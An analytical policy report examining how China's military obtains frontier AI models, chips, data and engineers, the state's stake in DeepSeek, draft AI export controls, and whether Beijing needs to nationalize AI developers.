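3. Officials assign some of the engineers to defence service, for which the 2010 law made most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable.
4. If the authorities treat the model as a military product, they can use the mobilization system for military research to have the laboratory keep developing it.
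5. The company applies for compensation for its direct losses.

The fourth step would come close to military control of the research, the highest level of access, without a change of ownership. Under the 2010 law, mobilization measures ended once the threat had passed, and the government had to return what it had requisitioned. Returning the servers would not delete any copies of the weights that the unit had made.

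## What the military cannot get through these channels

To turn a model's weights into a working military system, a unit also needs chips, data about its own missions, good reason to trust the model's answers, and staff who can use and maintain the system. This is true whether the unit downloaded the weights, bought them or obtained them by legal order. Taking over an AI company would help the PLA with some of these needs but not others.

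### The newest models

DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it released the model, and Moonshot and Zhipu later planned to publish theirs within two weeks of release. Most of the PLA's delay comes after the weights are published. Many tenders give the supplier three to six months to deliver, so a unit that picks the newest model when it signs the contract will receive one that is three to six months old. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which would put the new system roughly ten to thirteen months behind the American frontier. The unit could then catch up with later Chinese releases by replacing the model file, if the new model fits on its servers and the contract allows the change.

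The military can get models this way only while developers publish the weights. According to CNAS, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance all released their new models with open weights around the Lunar New Year of 2026, though ByteDance has normally kept its flagship Doubao models on its own cloud. By November, Alibaba was also withholding the weights of its newest flagship. A unit on a closed network cannot use a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so it would have to persuade the company to install a private copy.

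The PLA could probably buy such a copy of an ordinary closed model, since Zhipu already installs models on customers' premises. An unreleased model that a company trained to break into networks is harder to get. Some developers have reportedly weakened the cyber skills of their public models, so a Cyberspace Force unit may want the unreleased version. Getting it would require the company's cooperation or an order. Owning a developer would guarantee the PLA access to that developer's unreleased work, but where rivals still publish models of similar strength, this might give it a lead of only a few weeks.

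### Chips

The PLA's purchasing records are good evidence of its search for chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a press release from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, describes the company's study of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Cyberspace Force, the Rocket Force and the Aerospace Force.

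These records are weaker evidence than the release's title suggests. Washington banned sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, so some of the 177 records may date from before the ban. The Wire China, which uses the same company's data, warns that an award names the winning bidder but does not show that the goods were delivered. The study's author, John Costello, nevertheless said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). Some chips have almost certainly arrived, but the total could be well below what the tenders requested, since WireScreen itself found failed tenders and supplier shortages.

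Many of the chips were for uses other than language models. One Cyberspace Force unit wanted A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Thubron also mentions war games and simulations of nuclear explosions.

It is hard to tell how far the PLA has moved to Huawei's chips. McFaul and Bresnick found that many tenders require domestic technology, but they also counted hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. One, from July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips. WireScreen also found units seeking Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so a requirement for a domestic server does not prove that the chips inside are Chinese.

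The known purchases are small by AI industry standards. The figures below for the two military buyers come from WireScreen. The figure for Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, comes from Reuters' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The ByteDance figure is a reported plan, from TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025).

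| Buyer | Computing | Price |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | A cluster of 474 servers | 396 million yuan ($55 million) |
| PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | Rented time on AI chips | 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two Nvidia H200 chips | 874,700 yuan ($123,000) |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Seven months' use of eight-chip H200 servers, one of two such contracts | 441,700 yuan ($62,000) |
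| ByteDance | Huawei Ascend chips for 2026 | Over 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) |

The cybersecurity school wanted its rented servers for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. If the contract covers one server, it provides about 41,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek needed to train V3. That is plenty to adapt a downloaded model but far too little to build one.

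The price of computing time is not the main obstacle to building one, however. Another supplier in the Reuters records charged 10 yuan an hour for an H800. At that rate, the Joint Logistics Support Force's contract would buy 2 million hours, more than 70% of V3's total. But a training run needs thousands of linked chips at once, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. The military may already own a cluster of useful size. NUDT paid about 835,000 yuan per server, which at 2026 prices would buy two H200s or about ten A100s, so its cluster could be anything from mostly ordinary servers to several thousand older AI chips. But NUDT has not published a model that rivals those of the frontier developers, who also have more experienced staff.

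Everyone in China has trouble getting AI chips in large numbers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, which it considers very optimistic. Even then, the chips would provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. ByteDance's planned order alone is about a hundred times the size of the largest military contract that WireScreen found. The shortage is partly Beijing's choice. Washington began allowing some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* reports that the Chinese authorities blocked the country's AI companies from buying them, partly to protect the domestic chip industry.

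Nvidia repeated to Bloomberg its claim that the Chinese military has enough domestic chips. Both Nvidia and CFR have an interest here, since Nvidia profits from looser export controls and CFR was arguing to keep the controls in place. Nvidia's claim is reasonable for running models, because two eight-chip Huawei servers can hold one of the largest open-weight models, but it is much less convincing for training new ones.

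A bigger budget would meet most of the PLA's everyday needs. Cooperating with a developer could also give it time on a larger computing cluster than its own. State ownership of the developer would let the government move chips from paying customers to the armed forces, but would not increase the number of chips. American chip controls could also slow the developers on whom the PLA relies. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

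### Data and the people who adapt the models

A unit can rent chips from a commercial data centre, but it cannot safely send classified data there or to the model's developer, so its own staff or an integrator with a clearance must adapt the model. Either can use standard tools to fine-tune it on military vocabulary. Teaching a text model to interpret raw radar signals is much harder, because the model has to accept a new kind of input and needs further training on a large scale. The developers' staff have the most experience of such work.

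Some suppliers have very little expertise. WireScreen identified 374 firms behind the chip purchases, from large listed companies to one-person shells that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Some had switched from food trading to selling AI chips. These firms sold hardware, and a shell set up to get around sanctions doesn't need engineers, so they are weak evidence about the average software integrator. But they show that a military buyer may accept a supplier with no technical record when it badly wants the product.

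The PLA also lacks data that no supplier can provide. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Several of the writers worried about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses its data, and about its ability to develop high-end sensors. The articles predate the rush to language models, but according to SANA, Syria's state news agency, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* says Chinese researchers still see a shortage of realistic, varied data as an obstacle to drones that recognize what they see. The commission suggests that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could help reduce the shortage.

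The military can pay for sensors, exercises and people to label the results. Closer cooperation would help with adaptation if the developer's engineers could work on military premises, but under the licensing rules described in 2021, a company with foreign shareholders could not get the necessary approvals. State ownership has its clearest advantage here because a fully state-owned developer with no foreign investors could qualify, but even that developer would lack data on what American radars look like in wartime.

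### Trust

Chinese leaders want AI to advise commanders partly because they doubt their own officers. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and The Decoder reports that the leadership fears being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. But an officer with poor judgement will also find it harder to notice a poor recommendation from the AI.

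PLA writers know that AI systems make mistakes. In the 59 articles CSET reviewed, many experts worried that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. CSET also reports concern about weak testing practices, network security, and communications in an intense conflict. A brigade that loses its link to headquarters cannot use a model that runs there. Language models can also give fluent explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers, so a commander who asks why a model chose one target over another may get a convincing argument for the wrong target.

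Many of these experts still favoured using military AI once it was trustworthy. PLA evaluators of DeepSeek later took a similar position after seeing it suggest dangerous targets. Josh Baughman, an American analyst of PLA writing, found that Chinese military media shared the American concern about whether AI can be trusted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*.

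Better testing would reduce this gap more than a better contract would. The PLA could fund independent testers and exercises in which a model's advice can fail without killing anyone. A developer could help by sharing its records of the model's errors, though it would know little about battlefield conditions. Nationalizing the developer would not make its model invent fewer facts, and it might make the model's faults harder to report if the company gained the influence over inspectors that state arms companies have.

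### Putting the systems to use

The PLA spreads its public AI purchases over many small contracts and suppliers, so one unit may fix an error that remains in another unit's system. The Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's shared networks, would be the natural operator of a single well-maintained model, but there is no clear public sign that it runs one.

Small contracts also have advantages. CSET researchers argue in *Foreign Affairs* that rapid experiments teach the PLA something even when individual systems fail. Some AI has moved beyond the trial stage. According to SANA, the commission reported that PLA exercises in 2026 included AI that recognized targets, allocated fire among weapons and supported command decisions. Frontier developers probably contributed little to these systems, since recognizing targets and allocating fire do not require a language model.

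The purges may make procurement officers wary of unfamiliar suppliers, but they have not stopped small AI purchases. The number of published awards rose in 2024 while investigators were removing senior procurement officials. The damage is more likely to show in large shared projects, which require a senior officer to take responsibility.

There seems to be no public figure for how many Chinese officers have training in AI. Their lack of combat experience is better documented. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS study of its readiness, takes its title from a Chinese expression for the bad habits of an army at peace. An officer without combat experience has little to compare a model's advice with, and simulated battles are only a partial substitute.

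More money could make the fragmentation worse if units spent it on more separate trials. Stationing the developers' engineers with the units that use their models would probably help the most. Ownership of the developers would make this easier, but the PLA would still have to train its own officers and decide who maintains the systems.

### The Pentagon's contracts

The US military deals directly with the leading private laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Although these are upper limits rather than payments, together they exceed the total of the priced PLA notices in CSET's two-year study. No known PLA contract with a frontier developer is nearly as large, though a secret one could exist.

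Direct contracts have not given the Pentagon secure access either. In 2026 it classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The CSET researchers say the decision effectively cut a leading developer off from government work. A PLA unit that has already downloaded a model does not risk losing access to it in this way.

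| Gap | Chinese military | US military |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Weeks to months late, and dependent on publication or a private deal | Direct contracts, which either side can end |
| Chips | Scarce for training, probably sufficient for running models | A clear advantage in computing power |
| Data | Secrecy keeps it from developers; little combat experience | The same secrecy, but more operational experience |
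| Trust | Leaders may use AI in place of officers they doubt | Policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Putting systems to use | Small scattered contracts, purges | Slow procurement |

The same researchers describe American procurement as moving at a "glacial pace" and want laboratories to place engineers and data scientists inside the military. These are also the people the PLA most lacks. The US military has contracts with the world's strongest AI companies and still struggles with secrecy, unreliable answers and slow procurement, so similar contracts with DeepSeek or Zhipu would not be enough to solve these problems for the PLA.

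## Whether access makes nationalization unnecessary

Beijing can already get much of what it would want from owning the frontier developers, and a takeover could damage them, so some analysts expect the companies to stay private. The evidence supports this view for the AI that PLA units now request, but less strongly for a future model so powerful that the government would want to keep it from everyone else.

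### The argument that access is enough

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The PLA can download strong Chinese models and run them on its own networks.
2. It can hire integrators to install and adapt them.
3. If a developer holds something back, the state can press it to cooperate or oblige it by law.
4. Ownership would slow the company down, drive away researchers and foreign customers, and make military ties impossible to deny.
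5. Beijing would therefore lose more than it gained by taking the companies over.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2026, makes the fullest case that Beijing has less need to seize private companies because it can steer them through procurement, model registration, national plans and the supply of computing. The article predicts that the state will build a "strategic exoskeleton" of computing centres, standards and joint projects around the industry. A state-run laboratory could lose its best researchers and spend its time reporting to officials, and might then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

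Nye and Sun (2026) suggest in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that Beijing may rarely need to give orders. They describe private firms that adjust their business to state goals before anyone tells them to, because the state controls much of the advanced computing they need. A developer that adapts its models to Huawei's chips fits this description, but volunteering an unpublished model to the Cyberspace Force would be a much bigger step.

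*Soft Nationalization*, an essay about the United States, similarly argues that a government can satisfy nearly all its security concerns by combining policy tools, and would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that Washington would instead end up running frontier AI as a single government project. Beijing has more tools than Washington, so the essay's argument is stronger for China. But weaker courts and fewer constitutional limits would also make a takeover legally easier there. If Beijing holds back, the main reason must be the damage a takeover would do to the companies.

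There is good public evidence of access through downloads and integrators, but little on how the state would treat an unwilling developer in peacetime, and nobody has measured what the state would lose by taking ownership. The Cairo Review cites Chinese policy documents that promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and more computing, and takes them as a sign that Beijing worries about losing talent. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The loss of foreign business is easier to believe, since MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. Deniability is worth less than it used to be because the Pentagon has listed Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies while both are private, so they already bear part of the penalty that state ownership would bring. Still, Alibaba can fight its listing by disputing its ties to SASAC, which it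 could not do if it were state-owned.

Nationalization could also cost China influence abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to make foreign users depend on Chinese technology. Foreign companies would probably be warier of building on models from a state-owned laboratory.

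### What access does not give the military

When a developer publishes a model, China's rivals get it too. The House committee wrote that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If the finding is right, the PLA gained a powerful hacking tool for free, but so did American and Taiwanese defenders.

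Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and a published model can find 60 of them. A defender who runs the model first can fix those 60, and an attacker with the same model will then find little. An attacker with a secret model that finds 80 flaws, including the same 60, still has 20 to use. But many organizations fix flaws slowly, so a published model remains useful for attacking them. The secret model matters most against well-defended targets, the ones a military cyber force cares about.

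Neither a download nor a support contract gives the PLA exclusive use of a model, a say in what the company trains next, or the power to stop it from publishing. If AI became decisive in war, the military would want these powers more than anything it can get from an integrator.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, comes closest to making a case against access as a substitute for nationalization. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The article argues that Beijing wants both to spread AI through the economy and to make frontier breakthroughs that would secure "sovereign control of general intelligence". It cites an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 and an August action plan that tied frontier models to targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

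If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI than about reaching AGI, Beijing has little reason to reserve a model for the armed forces. It might have such a reason later if the Jamestown article is right. But the article also describes the state building computing centres and setting standards while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into working products. That kind of "sovereign control" would not require the state to own the companies.

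Exclusive use of an AI model is also worth more to a country that leads in AI. Chinese models trail American ones, so American defenders would often already have something as good as a secret Chinese model. By keeping its models secret, Beijing would give up the benefits of open release for a fairly small military gain. Secrecy would be more worthwhile if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

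- A laboratory becomes indispensable but resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious security or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Developers rely on foreign computing or foreign capital to a degree that Beijing finds unacceptable.

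Even then, the article predicts tighter licensing, compulsory government access and state control of computing before any expropriation. Some of the conditions it describes are already partly met. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and American companies have built models that they consider too dangerous to release freely. Beijing has responded with investment and draft export rules but has not seized any frontier developer. This fits the prediction, although nobody knows how severe a shock would have to be to prompt expropriation.

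### What Beijing has owned and what it has left private

The state-owned defence conglomerates, the obvious precedent for state ownership, are weak evidence of whether Beijing would take over a company like Moonshot. They grew out of government ministries that ran arms factories under the planned economy, so Beijing never took them from private founders. They also depend on the state as their main military customer, while the frontier developers compete with one another and sell to millions of civilians.

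Huawei is a better comparison. China's plan to do without American hardware depends on Huawei's chips. Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that the company might count as effectively state-owned, given how Chinese unions work. Its founder's team still runs it, however, and American sanctions did not lead Beijing to take formal ownership. When sanctions threatened Huawei's Honor phone business in 2020, a group of buyers that included a Shenzhen state company bought only that business. The case supports the substitution argument, though Huawei appears willing to cooperate, so Beijing has had no need to force it.

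The crackdown on internet companies, which Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) dates from 2020 to late 2022, was a test of how Beijing treats private firms it distrusts. By mid-2021, some months after officials stopped Ant's share sale, Ant was discussing a joint venture with state-owned firms, according to The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping's Complicated Quest for the State Corporate Technology Complex* (2021). Jack Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. Yet the state did not nationalize Alibaba or Ant, and from late 2022 it loosened its restrictions to help the economy grow.

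War on the Rocks describes Beijing's approach to these companies as opportunistic rather than strict command and control. That fairly describes the crackdown, which showed that the state could break a founder's power without owning his company. The crackdown is only a partial test, though, because the dispute was about finance and market power. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) warned that Beijing's relatively hands-off treatment of AI could change as the technology's power became clearer.

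In chipmaking, by contrast, the state became an owner because factories were expensive and strategically important. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, began in 2000 with private and foreign investors, and state shareholders later became its largest owners. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a paper by the German research institute MERICS, finds that the state reserves its heaviest support for semiconductors, which need enormous amounts of capital. State money also brought corruption and waste to the chip funds, which gives Beijing a reason to be careful about repeating the experience.

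The state can also take control of a company because it is failing financially. In 2018 the insurance regulator took direct control of Anbang, a private insurer whose chairman prosecutors had charged with economic crimes. The losses at Zhipu and MiniMax are far too small to prompt a takeover while investors keep funding them. But frontier AI increasingly resembles chipmaking in its need for capital, so the state could end up owning more of the developers without deciding to nationalize them for military reasons.

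### The state's stake in DeepSeek

In 2026 a state fund bought into DeepSeek, a frontier developer that had relied on the hedge fund High-Flyer until it took its first outside investment that year. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. The Standard's *China’s DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, though Fortune (2026) also names the fund among DeepSeek's backers.

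The fund's share must be small. The round raised a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), and Liang himself provided about 20 billion of it. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that another investor paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265%, which values the company at 350.88 billion yuan. At that price, all the outside investors bought less than 9% in total. Since the battery maker CATL put in about 5 billion yuan, the state fund can hold at most about 7%, and probably much less because Tencent was also among the biggest backers. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) found that Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese company, so he can outvote the fund even though it has voting rights.

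Analysts interpret the investment differently. Before the deal closed, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described DeepSeek as turning from a self-funded outsider into a state-backed national champion. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, disagrees. She thinks the state is managing an entire supply chain. The fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. If DeepSeek designs its models for Huawei's chips, other developers have more reason to use those chips too.

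Zhang's explanation fits better because DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei on its V4 models and the fund's stake is too small to give it control of the company. The choice of chips still matters to the PLA, which could run the resulting models on hardware that Washington cannot cut off.

A second round followed within months. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reported in October that DeepSeek was close to raising 100 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion before the new money, and planned to list in Shanghai. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. If Liang bought none of the new shares, his stake would fall from 81.6% to about 68%. That would be just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for the biggest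 decisions, such as a merger. His share of the votes would be higher if the new investors also joined through his partnership, and lower after a public share sale.

### Control without ownership

A minority stake like the one in DeepSeek gives the state a vote and a reason to ask questions, but it does not in itself give the PLA a better model. Three other arrangements would come closer to doing that, and the state could combine them.

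The third level of access is **a secure military copy**. The developer installs its newest unpublished model on a closed PLA network and replaces it with each new version, but still decides what to train. The United States has a similar arrangement for testing. According to the Cairo Review, a 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to models for 30 days before release. A PLA unit with the same access would be a month ahead of the public, and further ahead if the developer never published the model.

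**Seconded staff.** Developers lend engineers to a military unit, or the unit places its own engineers inside the company. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has put software engineers inside the US National Security Agency to assist cyber operations against China. The same article finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are "deeply involved" with the arms industry. It was published before two House committees reported that people linked to the Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu, but those reports do not establish that Zhipu lent any staff. The closest known Chinese example is Baidu's joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group. Seconded engineers would address the PLA's shortage of people who can adapt models, but they would need secrecy clearances, and some might change jobs rather than accept the posting.

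The parent company could create a dedicated subsidiary with only Chinese shareholders, which would hold the military licences and train a special version of the parent's model on secret data. This would get around the rules against foreign investors in sensitive defence work, and the parent could keep its civilian customers abroad, though American officials might still punish it. If the PLA paid for the subsidiary's training runs and chose their purpose, it would have the fourth level of access there while private shareholders still owned the parent.

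Beijing is also preparing a way to limit foreign access to Chinese models. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in summer 2026 to discuss such limits, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a model's core technology, including its weights, could need a licence if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's best. Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold.

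The commerce ministry justified the rules as a way to prevent misuse, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), stressed preventing the outflow of core technologies. The rules would serve either aim, and both are probably real.

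The draft would bar companies from exporting high-performance AI agents used in defence systems and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A developer that used core data to adapt a model for the PLA could sell that version only in China. This would give companies another reason to put military work in a separate subsidiary.

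The proposal would still allow open publication. It excludes technology already in the public domain, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source exports. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register before they license listed model weights abroad or let a foreign buyer take control of the technology's owner.

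If the ministry later refused licences for the strongest models, Chinese customers, including the PLA, could still use them while foreigners could not. That would give Beijing much of the power to exclude rivals without buying shares. Refusing licences would not reserve a model for the military or let officers choose the next training run, and weights held by many Chinese firms would be hard to keep inside the country.

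### Signs of closer control

Outsiders could see some signs of a move from one level of access to the next, but most also have ordinary explanations.

| Move | What outsiders might see | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From downloads to paid support | Award notices that name a developer or its subsidiary; job adverts for engineers with secrecy clearances | The buyer is a military hospital, or the clearances are for civilian government work |
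| From paid support to unpublished models, staff or computing | A new subsidiary with only Chinese shareholders; company engineers who write papers with military units; a model that the company describes but does not sell | Banks and ministries also want private versions |
| From those to power over research | Several developers stop publishing weights at once; a large training run on state computing leads to no product; well-known researchers stop publishing | Paid access earns more, the run failed, or rivals hired the researchers |
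| From power over research to ownership | State investors pass a third of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and then half; the founder leaves; a listed company withdraws from the stock exchange | The company ran short of money |

Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of its newest flagship closed belongs in the third row, but is weak evidence alone. Alibaba can earn more from a closed model, and the model's release came after the draft export rules. Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, who sees Beijing balancing international sales against strategic control. The reduced cyber skills in recent Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot models are also ambiguous, because a company may have removed those skills for good or kept a stronger version for selected customers. If Moonshot and DeepSeek also closed their best models within a few weeks and gave no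 commercial reason, a government instruction would be much more likely.

DeepSeek's planned listing may offer the best chance to check. A prospectus would normally disclose the main shareholders, any special voting rights and the largest customers, although Chinese rules let companies leave out state secrets. It would also show whether the state institutions that invested in the second round got voting rights, as the AI fund reportedly did in the first.

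Charles Sun writes on QOSHE that Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registration databases, court records and academic archives, and warns that procurement data could follow. If the PLA's procurement notices disappeared, analysts would lose the best evidence of which companies it pays. They also could not treat the disappearance as a sign of nationalization, since Beijing might only want to hide routine purchases from American sanctions officials.
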